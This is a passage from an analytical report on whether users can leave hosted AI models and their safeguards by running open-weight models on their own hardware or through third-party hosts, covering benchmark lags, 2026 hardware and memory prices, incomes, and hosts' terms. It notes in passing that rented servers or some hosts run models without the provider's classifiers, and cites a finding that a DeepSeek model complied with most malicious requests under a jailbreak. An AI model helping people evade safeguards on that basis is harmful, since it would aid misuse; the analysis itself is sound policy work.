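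Researchers disagree about whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it has grown since January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that in each new era of AI, open models have matched the closed model that began it in about half the time they needed in the era before. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. But the answer depends heavily on what counts as matching. According to *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek's R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores after only 4.3 months.

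The lag due to model size has to be estimated from two separate studies. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, models that run on home hardware were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, while open models of any size were 3 months behind. The difference, roughly 3 to 9 months, is the lag due to size. This estimate is crude because the two studies used different benchmarks.

By August 2026, small open-weight models had nearly caught up with some much larger ones on one measure. Willison (2026) points out that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. At 4.5 bits per weight, the Qwen model takes about 15 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB gaming card. Three models have since overtaken it in its size class, led by Qwen4 35B A3B, according to Artificial Analysis' ranking of small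 open-weight models, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

Laptop owners have benefited from this progress without buying new hardware. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory scored 10 on the index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The laptop is still expensive, and an index score is weak evidence that a small model can do a large model's work.

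Households can no longer run the most capable open-weight models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking in July 2026. Governments and large companies can run Kimi K3 on their own servers, so the open lag is the right measure for them but not for households.

### How many questions a local model answers well

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tried to measure how much of people's actual use a local model could take over, which lags in months don't show. They tested over 20 local models on more than a million single questions: 500,000 real prompts to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning questions, 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 26,500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each local answer with one from the much larger Qwen3-235B,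 and a win or a tie counted as a success. The other sets have reference answers.

| Model | Average success | Smallest device that holds it at 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% | Basic laptop, 8 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | Better laptop, 16 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | Better laptop, 16 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | High-end gaming card, 24 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.4% | Large-memory desktop, 128 GB |

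Someone who quantizes a model from 16 bits to 4 to fit it on the device should expect to lose about five points.

The study's best-known figure is higher, with local models able to answer 88.7% of the questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues scored each question by whichever of the 20-odd models did best on it. Users can't choose a model that way, because they would need to know which answer is right. The method also counts lucky guesses as successes. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

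The averages also understate how well local models handle ordinary chat, because they weight the four sets equally even though the two exams make up less than 4% of the questions. gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts, 80.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions, 64.9% of the reasoning questions and 51.5% of the SuperGPQA questions. The ChatGPT score is the most relevant to everyday use, but the model gpt-oss-120b had to match, Qwen3-235B, was itself an open-weight model and not the best hosted one. Each prompt also stood alone, whereas people often continue a conversation or paste in long documents.

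The success rate of the best single local model rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The test machines also gained memory, from a 24 GB card to a 48 GB card and then a 128 GB desktop. Most of the improvement didn't depend on the larger machines, because Qwen3-32B fits on the 24 GB card at 4-bit precision and would still score about 65% after losing five points to the lower precision.

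Progress was much slower on the hardest problems. *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a blog post enthusiastic about local models, quotes the study's results on reasoning problems at five levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 7.9% to 31.7% on the second-hardest level, but only from 3.3% to 4.7% on the hardest. These results are from October 2025, and today's small models would surely do better, although the ranking of tasks by difficulty has probably changed less.

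Phones did worst. On an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 GB of memory, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B answered 38.0% of questions correctly and took an average of 37 seconds for each. On a Mac desktop, the same model answered 44.5% correctly and took 3.5 seconds for each. A phone with 4 GB of memory would need an even weaker model.

### Coding agents

A coding agent has to read a project, change several files and run tests, and one mistake can ruin the result. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes a July 2026 test in which imec engineers gave four models the same 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming problems. The engineers ran all four models through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

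| Model | Hardware | Tasks solved | Users before it feels slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | One H200 data-centre processor | 37.1% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four H200s | 41.9% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight B200 data-centre processors | 63.3% | Fewer than 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's servers | 62.5% | Not applicable |

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 differed by half a task, which is effectively a tie. Qwen3.6-35B solved about 24 tasks, compared with 40 for Opus 4.8. That gap is much wider than one would expect from the index scores of small and large open models, though the newer Qwen 3.8 might narrow it.

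The "single GPU" in this test is an H200 with 141 GB of memory, not a gaming card. imec ran the model at 8 bits per weight, which takes 35 GB. The model also ran on a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop with 128 GB, but there it could serve only one person and took almost three times as long as Claude Code with Opus 4.8. A 24 GB gaming card would need a version with about 4 bits per weight, which imec did not test.

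Ellis (2026), who runs a small software company, describes the effects of that compression first-hand in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. Ellis bought a professional graphics card to run Qwen models, and it paid for itself within two or three months. But Ellis doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised, because they get stuck in loops and make things up, especially when quantized to fit a consumer card.

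How closely the user supervises the model therefore matters as much as its success rate. A model that fails on most whole tasks is no use to someone who hands one over and comes back an hour later, but a programmer who reads every change can catch a weak model's mistakes and still save time. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, a reader with access to both Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B says they sometimes choose Qwen because it requires close supervision, which helps them keep understanding the code.

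If a home computer has enough memory to run a good model, the main drawback is that it runs more slowly. In a small test by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 solved 37.5% of 80 terminal tasks on a Mac with 128 GB of memory and 39.7% on a server with eight data-centre processors, but the Mac took 11 times as long.

Fable 5 had already replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model when imec ran its test. Cloutier and colleagues found Kimi K3 ahead of Fable 5 as well on a combined score for agent tasks. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Someone who leaves a provider gives up those tools or has to replace them.

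### Languages of poorer regions

These measurements provide little evidence about people who don't write in English. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, for example, removed all non-English prompts from their ChatGPT set. Soualhi's exam results suggest that, at 4 bits, the larger Gemma model would answer about 61% of the questions correctly in English, 42% in Swahili and 18% in Yoruba. A laptop assistant that is fairly useful to an English speaker may do barely better than chance on such questions in Yoruba.

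A Yoruba speaker who switches from a hosted model to a local one loses only the difference in how well the two models handle Yoruba. Hosted models tend to be weaker in Yoruba too, so a low local score doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. The speaker would lose 12 points if the hosted model scored 30% on the same questions, and 62 points if it scored 80%. The loss is probably nearer 62 points, because a small model has little room for languages that are rare in its training data and a large one has much more.

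People who also read English can avoid much of this loss by writing to the local model in English. Those who can't are often people with less schooling, who are also less likely to own a good computer. They face both the cost of a machine and the loss of quality, which is greater on cheaper machines.

### What leaving means for different kinds of work

Someone with a good laptop or a gaming graphics card can switch from a hosted model to a local one and usually get nearly as good answers to everyday questions in English. If they stay with the hosted model, they are bound by its safeguards mostly by choice. Someone with only a cheap phone doesn't have that choice. But everyday questions rarely trigger the safeguards, so neither person has much reason to switch because of them.

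A programmer who wants help with routine code, and who checks it, can use a local model running on a gaming graphics card. Delegating whole coding tasks at the level of Opus 4.8 requires either a hosted model or a server that only an organisation would buy.

The loss is different when a programmer leaves a hosted model because of a safeguard. Flagged security requests to Fable 5 already fall back to the older Opus 4.8, so for those requests the programmer gives up only Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 less capable than Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, the field in which the classifiers intervene. A company that can run GLM-5.2 may therefore still lose some capability, even though the two models tied in imec's test. An independent security researcher with a gaming card would lose far more.

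Expert scientific work is the hardest to switch to a local model. On SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions, the best single local model scored 51.5%, while three hosted models scored 66.5% when the best of them was used for each question. In the set of reasoning questions, local models solved only about 41% of those in architecture and engineering, even though a question counted as solved if any one of several models got it right. They did well on 99% of the ordinary chat prompts in the same field, so a chemist or an engineer may be able to use a local model for correspondence and reports but not for the hardest calculations.

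A wealthy laboratory can buy the server that runs GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but it can't buy a copy of a closed model's weights. A laboratory whose research needs the best closed model therefore depends on the provider as much as a student with only a phone does, and it can get the safeguards loosened only by asking the provider for an exemption.

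## What the hardware costs and who can afford it

The argument's third step, that most people cannot afford the hardware, is true of only some machines. A laptop that runs a small model costs about $500, a desktop that holds gpt-oss-120b costs at least about $3,400, and a server for the largest open-weight models costs several hundred thousand dollars. Prices rose sharply in 2026 because AI data centres and home computers compete for the same memory chips.

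### Prices in late 2026

Prices rose the most for the desktops best suited to local inference. Framework, a small American computer maker, announced one with 128 GB of memory in February 2025 at $1,999. By July 2026 it cost $3,449, according to Notebookcheck's *Framework launches world's first mini-ITX desktop PC*. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, the desktop in imec's coding test, also has 128 GB. NVIDIA raised its price from $3,999 to $4,699 without changing the hardware, and the company's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributes the increase to a memory shortage.

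Other makers' prices are similar. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026), a blog post from October, lists a Minisforum desktop with 128 GB at $3,799 and one from Beelink at $4,349. AMD's own version launched in the US at $3,999, at first only for in-store pickup, according to TweakTown's *AMD's Ryzen AI Halo AI mini PC launches in the US*. Laptop prices rose less. In June 2026 Apple raised the price of its budget laptop, the MacBook Neo, by $100 and the MacBook Pro by $300, according to Fortune (2026).

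| Machine | Earlier price | Price in 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 (March 2026) | $699 (June) | 17% |
| MacBook Pro | $1,699 (early June 2026) | $1,999 (late June) | 18% |
| Framework Desktop, 128 GB | $1,999 (February 2025) | $3,449 (October) | 73% |
| Minisforum MS-S1 Max, 128 GB | $2,299 (launch) | $3,799 (October) | 65% |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 (October 2025) | $4,699 (February) | 18% |

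Shops often charge more for gaming cards than the maker's list price. NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, at $1,999 in January 2025, and a buyer also needs a PC to put it in. Makers of large servers rarely publish prices, but a server with eight H200 data-centre processors costs very roughly $300,000.

### Why memory became scarce

Framework's founder, Patel (2026), has kept a public log of the company's price changes since December 2025, titled *Navigating the volatile silicon market*. Patel explains that a single rack of NVIDIA's GB300 servers contains 17 terabytes of the type of memory used in thin laptops, enough for a thousand laptops. A large AI data centre has thousands of these racks. Only three big companies make memory chips, and they hesitated to build new factories after decades of booms followed by gluts. New factories take years to build, and the chip makers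 sell to data centres first because the margins are higher.

Framework charged about $10 per gigabyte for laptop memory in December 2025 and $13 to $18 by March 2026. In July the company that supplies Framework with a newer type of module more than doubled its prices. TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026) reports that Framework then raised the price of a 32 GB module from $439 to $800 and a 64 GB module from $849 to $1,600. But in September Framework found a cheaper batch and refunded part of the difference to customers who had already paid.

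Shop prices lag behind chip prices because companies first sell the machines they built with cheaper chips. Patel reports that Framework ran out of its older 8 GB machines only in November 2026, and then raised the price of its entry-level laptop. Some buyers of cheap computers are therefore only now paying higher prices because of a shortage that began a year ago.

### What a more expensive machine can run

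Framework recommends a model for each version of its desktop. For the 32 GB version, it suggests Qwen3.8-27B in a 4-bit format, which takes 17.6 GB of memory. For the 128 GB version, it suggests DeepSeek V4 Flash in a format with about 2 bits per weight, which takes 90.9 GB. The Qwen model scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, so someone with everyday questions may gain little from the 128 GB version.

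People with more money can run larger models. In September, Framework began taking orders for a desktop with 192 GB of memory. *Объём 4,5 литра, кулер Noctua и «шашечки»* (MPAK, 2026) gives its price as €7,800. The company suggests linking four of them, which would provide 768 GB and cost €31,200. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, would fit because it takes about 560 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. It would generate at most 15 tokens a second for one user, because the machines would take turns, each running its own layers of the model. A rich enthusiast or a small firm could therefore run a trillion-parameter model slowly, though Kimi K3 would still be too big.

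In March 2026, Apple stopped offering its Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB of memory, according to Digital Matters. A single one could have held GLM-5.2, which takes about 424 GB at 4.5 bits.

### Cheap phones and laptops

The shortage has hurt the cheapest products most, because memory is a large share of their cost. The research firm Omdia estimated that the memory in a phone selling for under $100 would cost its maker about $70 in the third quarter of 2026, up from $14 a year before, according to TechNews' *AI 帶動記憶體成本狂飆，百美元平價手機恐面臨絕版危機* (2026). That leaves little for the screen, battery and other parts.

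IDC, another research firm, expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027. They shipped 533 million in 2025, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). The share of new phones that cost less than $200 would fall from 42% to 19%. IDC had previously forecast 285 million for 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). IDC also expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. That implies an average of about $455 in 2025 and $585 in 2026. Part of the increase comes from companies dropping cheap models rather than charging more for the same phone.

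The fall in phone shipments affects poorer regions most. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith forecast in August that shipments to emerging markets would fall by more than 20% during the year (*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026). They expect expensive phones to be less affected, partly because interest-free payment plans are common in countries like the US and the UK. IDC (2026) forecast in May that shipments would fall by only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of new phones cost more than $800. But poor people in rich countries are affected too. US sales of phones under $100 fell by 64% in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *The memory crisis is killing off sub-$100 smartphones* (2026).

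When phone shipments fall, many people will keep an old phone for longer or buy a used one, and will wait longer for a phone with enough memory to run even a small model. They can still use a hosted model on the old phone.

Memory costs are also pushing affordable PCs out of the market, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026). IDC expects companies to ship 227 million PCs in 2027, the fewest since 2005, at prices 15.7% higher than in 2026. Some shops still sold laptops with 16 GB of memory for under $500 in December 2026, but Gangwar reports IDC's warning that this may be the last holiday season for such deals.

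IDC has revised these forecasts repeatedly. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and the average phone to cost $523 in 2026. By December, IDC expected no relief until the second half of 2028.

### Whether a machine pays for itself

Someone who can afford a machine may still find it cheaper to use a hosted model. A $4,699 DGX Spark costs $131 a month over 36 months, before electricity. The owner breaks even only if the same work would cost at least that much on someone else's server.

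Suppose a hosted copy of a small open-weight model costs $0.30 per million tokens. A customer who spends $131 a month then gets 435 million tokens. A Spark running nonstop for one user could generate at most 40 million tokens a month with a dense 32-billion-parameter model, or 425 million with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B, so it would never pay for itself at that price.

The result is different if the owner would otherwise use a more expensive closed model. Digital Matters gives the October 2026 price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Counting only written tokens, $131 buys 13 million. The Spark could write that many in about 22 hours with Qwen3-30B, or in a month of nearly eight hours a day with the dense model. But part of the saving comes from accepting lower-quality answers from a weaker model.

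The rise in hardware prices has moved the break-even point a long way:

| Price of a 128 GB machine | Cost per month | Tokens for the same money at $0.30 per million | At $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,999 (Framework, 2025) | $56 | 185 million | 5.6 million |
| $3,449 (Framework, 2026) | $96 | 319 million | 9.6 million |
| $4,699 (DGX Spark, 2026) | $131 | 435 million | 13.1 million |

Hosted model prices did not rise with hardware prices. Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5 to $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens on 1 September 2026 but cancelled the increase.

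Few people need close to 13 million tokens a month. Someone who asks 20 questions a day and gets 500-token answers uses about 300,000 a month, which would cost $3 at Sonnet 5's output price. If the model also wrote nine times as much hidden reasoning, the bill would be $30. Programmers who run coding agents all day use far more, which may be why Ellis's professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months.

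Electricity can make local inference more expensive than a hosted model even when the machine is free. If a desktop draws 200 watts and power costs $0.17 per kilowatt-hour, a month of nonstop use costs about $25. That works out to $0.62 per million tokens with the dense model, twice the assumed hosted price, but $0.06 with Qwen3-30B.

These sums somewhat overstate the cost of running a model locally. The machine may last more than three years, it can do other work, and its owner can sell it. Someone who bought Framework's desktop for $1,999 might even sell it at a profit today. A person who already has a gaming PC pays only for the electricity and the download. Leaving a provider costs them almost nothing, though the model they run at home may be much worse.

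### Why shared servers are cheaper

Most of a shared server's advantage comes from using each pass over the weights for many people at once. If 32 people share a Spark that runs the dense model, each pass over the 18 GB of weights yields 32 tokens instead of one.

The saving is smaller than 32-fold because the machine must also read each person's key-value cache. With conversations of about 4,000 tokens, each cache takes about 1.1 GB, so 32 take 34 GB. The machine then reads 52 GB for every 32 tokens. At 273 GB per second, it can generate about 167 tokens a second in total, compared with 15 for a single user. A month of nonstop use produces about 440 million tokens, just enough to break even at $0.30 per million before electricity. Each person gets about five tokens a second, which is slow but readable.

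Long conversations reduce the benefit. Coding agents keep whole projects in their caches and make the machine process a lot of text before it writes anything. This is probably why, as imec found, the Spark could serve only one programmer at a time.

A host with customers in many time zones can also keep its servers busy for most of the day and night. Someone who uses a Spark for an hour a day gets at most 1.7 million tokens a month from the dense model, at a cost of $79 per million. Cheaper hardware would help both households and hosts, but hosts would still have these two advantages.

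### The price in months of income

The table compares countries using monthly incomes of $3,750, $375 and $95. The first is close to the median personal income in the United States. The other two are the upper limits for lower-middle-income and low-income countries in the World Bank's July 2025 classification, which are national incomes of $4,495 and $1,135 per person a year. Because these figures are both upper limits and averages, the typical person in such countries has less, so the table makes the poorer countries look better off than they are.

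| Device | Price | $3,750 a month | $375 a month | $95 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget phone | $150 | 0.04 months | 0.4 months | 1.6 months |
| Laptop, 16 GB | $500 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| RTX 5090 card, without the PC | $1,999 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 21 |
| Framework Desktop, 128 GB | $3,449 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 36 |
| Server with eight H200s | $300,000 | 80 | 800 | 3,200 |

In the first column, someone who can save a tenth of their income would need nine months to buy the Framework desktop. It would take nearly eight years in the second column and 30 years in the third.

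The incomes are at market exchange rates because the price of an imported computer doesn't fall with local rents. Economists often adjust incomes for local prices, which makes poorer countries look richer because rent and food cost less there, but here that would overstate how easily people could buy the hardware.

Taxes add to the gap. Most large trading countries have signed an agreement that abolishes tariffs on computers, but many African countries have not. Most countries also charge value-added tax. If tariffs and value-added tax together added 25% to the price, the 128 GB desktop would cost 45 months of the lowest income instead of 36.

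People who pay for data by the gigabyte must also pay for the download. At $1 per gigabyte, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-32B would cost $18, nearly six days of the lowest income. By comparison, receiving 20 text answers a day from a hosted model uses little more than a megabyte a month. A local model needs no further data once downloaded, which helps people with an unreliable connection, but they still need a good connection for the download.

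Running a model yourself also takes electricity. More than 600 million people have no electricity at home, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. A small solar kit can charge a phone but can't run a desktop that draws 200 watts.

Switching from a $3-a-month hosted model to a Spark at $131 a month costs an extra $128 a month. That is about 3% of the highest of the three incomes, 34% of the middle one and more than all of the lowest. The argument's third step is therefore true of most of the world for anything larger than a laptop, and of nearly everyone for the largest servers. It is wrong about laptops in rich countries, where the typical adult earns the price of one in a few days.

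### Who already owns a suitable device

Many people already have a computer and don't need to buy anything, but poorer people are less likely to own one. UNESCO estimated in 2020 that half of the world's learners, and 89% of those in sub-Saharan Africa, had no computer at home. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2021 that 41% of adults in households earning under $30,000 a year had neither a desktop nor a laptop, compared with fewer than one in ten in households earning $100,000 or more.

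Phones are more common but far from universal. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, found in 2025 that the cheapest internet-capable phone cost 16% of an average month's income in low- and middle-income countries, and 48% for the poorest fifth of people there. Those figures predate the worst of the memory shortage. Such surveys also seldom record how much memory a device has, so they overstate how many people could run a useful model. A phone with 4 GB of memory counts as a smartphone in any survey, but it can only hold a model about the size of Qwen3-1.7B.

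Owners of gaming PCs are better placed to run a model themselves. But the most common graphics card among users of the game shop Steam had only 8 GB of memory in 2025, according to Valve, which runs the shop. Such a card can hold a 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B, which answered 57.5% of the questions in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests. Only a few percent of Steam users had the 24 GB needed for Qwen3-32B. Steam users chose their computers for gaming, so powerful cards are rarer in the rest of the population.

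### Who uses AI at all

The poorest people often don't use hosted models, so the safeguards on those models don't bind them. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In high-income countries, 94% of people used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries.

AI use follows a similar pattern. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North and 14% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Income doesn't explain everything, since the share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States. Use also varies within countries. Pew found that by early 2025 about half of American adults with a university degree had tried ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with no education beyond high school.

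A person in a rich country is more likely to be bound by a hosted safeguard than a person in a poor one. But the Global South has more AI users in total, despite its lower rate of use, because it has roughly four times as many working-age people as the North. Many of these users are in China and use Chinese providers, whose safeguards differ from those of American companies.

The argument best fits people who have a phone and an internet connection and regularly use a hosted model, but have no computer that could run a replacement. They may include a clerk in Nairobi, a student in Dhaka, or a low-income American without a laptop.

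### Firms, universities and governments

An institution can greatly lower the price per person by sharing one machine among many people. A single H200 processor costs very roughly $35,000, or $970 a month over three years. In imec's test, it served 32 programmers at once with Qwen3.6-35B, which works out to about $30 a month for each simultaneous user. If only one employee in five uses the model at any moment, the cost falls to about $6 a month per employee, not counting electricity and the salary of whoever maintains the machine.

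The best open-weight models are much more expensive to share. GLM-5.2 needed eight B200 processors, which are newer and cost more than H200s, and it served fewer than eight programmers at once before it felt slow. Even at the $300,000 assumed for the older server, each simultaneous user would cost more than $1,000 a month. A bank might pay that to keep its code and its customers' data on the premises. Few schools could afford it, and a university in a low-income country could pay dozens of salaries with the same money.

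A school could share a DGX Spark among 32 pupils for short questions, for about $4 a month each. That is still a lot in a country where incomes average $95 a month, but a ministry or a donor might pay it, whereas hardly any family there could buy the machine. Like the nurse in the hospital, the pupils would be outside the provider's safeguards only while they used the shared machine.

Two people with the same income can have quite different access to models. A junior employee of a large hospital may, until they leave the job, use a model on hardware worth more than their house, while a self-employed nurse depends on a public chatbot.

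Institutions also compete with households for the same machines. In May 2026, Patel reported that large orders from companies, on top of sales to consumers, had used up the 128 GB desktops that Framework had built with cheaper memory. Framework then raised the price for all later orders.

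## Open models on rented servers and vendor models built into phones

People who own no hardware can get around a provider's safeguards by using third-party hosts, which sell access to large open-weight models for a few dollars. This is the main exception to the second step of the argument, which holds that the only way around those safeguards is to run a comparable model on one's own hardware. Conversely, someone who runs a model on their own phone can still face a company's safeguards, because phone makers build small models into their devices and attach their own rules.

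### What a third-party host charges

Third-party hosts bill customers by the token. Many sell through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards each request to a company offering the chosen model. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) lists 29 hosts for that model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September. They include Google, Alibaba and smaller specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 19 hosts on OpenRouter.

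The table gives list prices per million tokens from October and November 2026. The monthly costs are for the person in the earlier example who asks 20 questions a day, and cover only the tokens the model writes. The last column shows the cost if the model also writes hidden reasoning nine times as long as its answers.

| Model and seller | Tokens read | Tokens written | Month of light use | With reasoning |
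|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, most common host price | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.36 | $3.60 |
| Kimi K3, most common host price | $3 | $15 | $4.50 | $45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI | $2 | $10 | $3 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic | $2 | $10 | $3 | $30 |

The last two prices come from *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (Blanco, 2026). Blanco points out that the newest Kimi model costs the same per token as its closed rivals. So switching to the best open models doesn't necessarily save money, but it doesn't require spending thousands of dollars on a machine either.

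These models are also much larger than anything a household could run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and would take about 310 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. People who use a host avoid the lag due to model size and face only the lag between open and closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the open-closed lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one. Private benchmarks would probably show a longer lag, as they did earlier in the year.

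Some hosts run models badly, but the differences between hosts can be small. The copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with results shown on OpenRouter scored between 89.1% and 91.0% on a graduate-level science test, and between 71.4% and 76.7% on a tool-use test.

Having many hosts also protects customers from the maker's decisions. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its peak price for V4 Flash, an older model, from $0.28 to $1.32 per million written tokens, but OpenRouter still listed the model at $0.30 in November. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers in July, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. It published the weights a week later, and seven companies were soon selling access.

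### Whose rules apply on a host's servers

The rules depend on the model as well as the host. The cloud company DigitalOcean sells access to both Claude and open-weight models. Anyone who uses Claude Fable 5 or its successors there must agree to have their requests kept for 30 days for safety reviews, and Anthropic may run classifiers on requests to its models. Amazon's cloud requires Claude customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported countries, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic can set these conditions because nobody else can sell Claude without its consent. An open-weight model comes with the refusals it learned in training, but the host decides whether to add other safeguards.

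Together AI's terms, updated in May 2026, prohibit obscene, pornographic and libellous material, and anything illegal or harmful to minors. Someone who leaves Anthropic over its ban on erotic chats would therefore face a similar ban. The terms also forbid customers to send medical or financial information "of any nature". Read literally, this stops customers from asking about their own symptoms, and stops hospitals from sending patient records without a separate agreement. The company may monitor use, and can suspend an account for breaking the terms or to prevent a credible risk of harm.

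Hosts often keep fewer records than Anthropic. Together AI lets customers turn off storage of requests and answers. DeepInfra's *Data privacy* says the company holds requests only in memory while processing them, except for Google and Anthropic models. Fireworks keeps no requests to open models unless the customer turns logging on, according to ConductAtlas' *Zero Data Retention for Open Model Prompts*. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, logging is an account setting. A host without records can still check each request as it arrives and identify the paying account, but it can't search months of past requests for patterns of misuse, which Anthropic does.

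The maker's written rules may still apply. Together AI makes customers responsible for obeying each model's licence, which prevails if it conflicts with Together AI's own terms. But a maker that never sees the requests has much less evidence of violations. Enforcement was opaque even where makers did see them. In 2023, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

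Moonshot AI has kept more control than most makers of open models. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Such agreements could require safeguards, but Moonshot AI's motive seems to be money. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports that the company has sought a 30% share from cloud companies, which usually pay the makers of Chinese open models nothing.

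Access to a hosted model can also depend on location. Together AI forbids any use that breaks export law, and US sanctions limit whom American hosts can serve. People whom American hosts turn away may still be able to use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, which also host it.

The host's customers are therefore bound by the host's safeguards rather than the original provider's. This adds a sixth position to the earlier five. How much freedom customers have depends on the host, and for most ordinary requests they would notice no difference.

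### Renting a server by the hour

People can also rent a whole server and install the model themselves. In April 2026, Together AI's H100 processors, which have 80 GB of memory each, cost from $3.49 an hour, according to Wyse's *Together AI* (2026). One H100 can run gpt-oss-120b. Renting one for an hour a day costs about $105 a month, slightly more than Framework's 128 GB desktop at $96 a month over three years. But the renter doesn't have to pay $3,449 upfront, and 16 hours over a weekend costs $56.

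Renting processors is a poor way for a single user to run the largest models. The Kimi K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, so the model needs at least 20 of these processors, which together cost about $70 an hour. The same money buys more than four million output tokens from a host, which can share its processors among many customers.

Someone who runs an open model on a rented server chooses the software, so no classifier examines the requests unless the renter installs one. This counts as local inference because the renter controls the hardware. The companies that own the servers still have terms of service and can end a rental, and a rule the US government proposed in 2024 would require them to verify foreign customers' identities. The main obstacle for most people is setting up and maintaining the server.

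### Free Chinese chatbots

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba also offer free chatbots that require no bank card or technical skill. These chatbots are hosted models, so someone who switches from ChatGPT to one of them exchanges one provider's rules for another's.

The biggest difference is in political restrictions. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that could subvert state power. In January 2025, *Wired* compared DeepSeek's R1 model in the company's app, on Together AI's servers and on one of the magazine's own computers. The app withheld or erased answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The other two copies lacked the app's filter but still showed some political bias from training. A third-party host can therefore run a Chinese model without some of its provider's political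 controls, just as it runs an American model without the provider's classifiers.

DeepSeek's models have been more permissive on other subjects. In September 2025, CAISI found that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Newer versions may behave differently.

Free Chinese chatbots seem to matter most in poorer countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, partly because DeepSeek doesn't require a fee or credit card. That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also has a free version. Microsoft also pointed to promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei.

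### What still keeps people from leaving

Anyone who already uses a hosted chatbot has the internet connection that a third-party host requires, but paying the host is harder. Together AI and DigitalOcean both require customers to pay in advance, and Together AI's minimum purchase is $5, about 5% of a month's income for someone on $95 a month. That $5 would buy more than a year of light use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned off, but someone with a free chatbot pays nothing.

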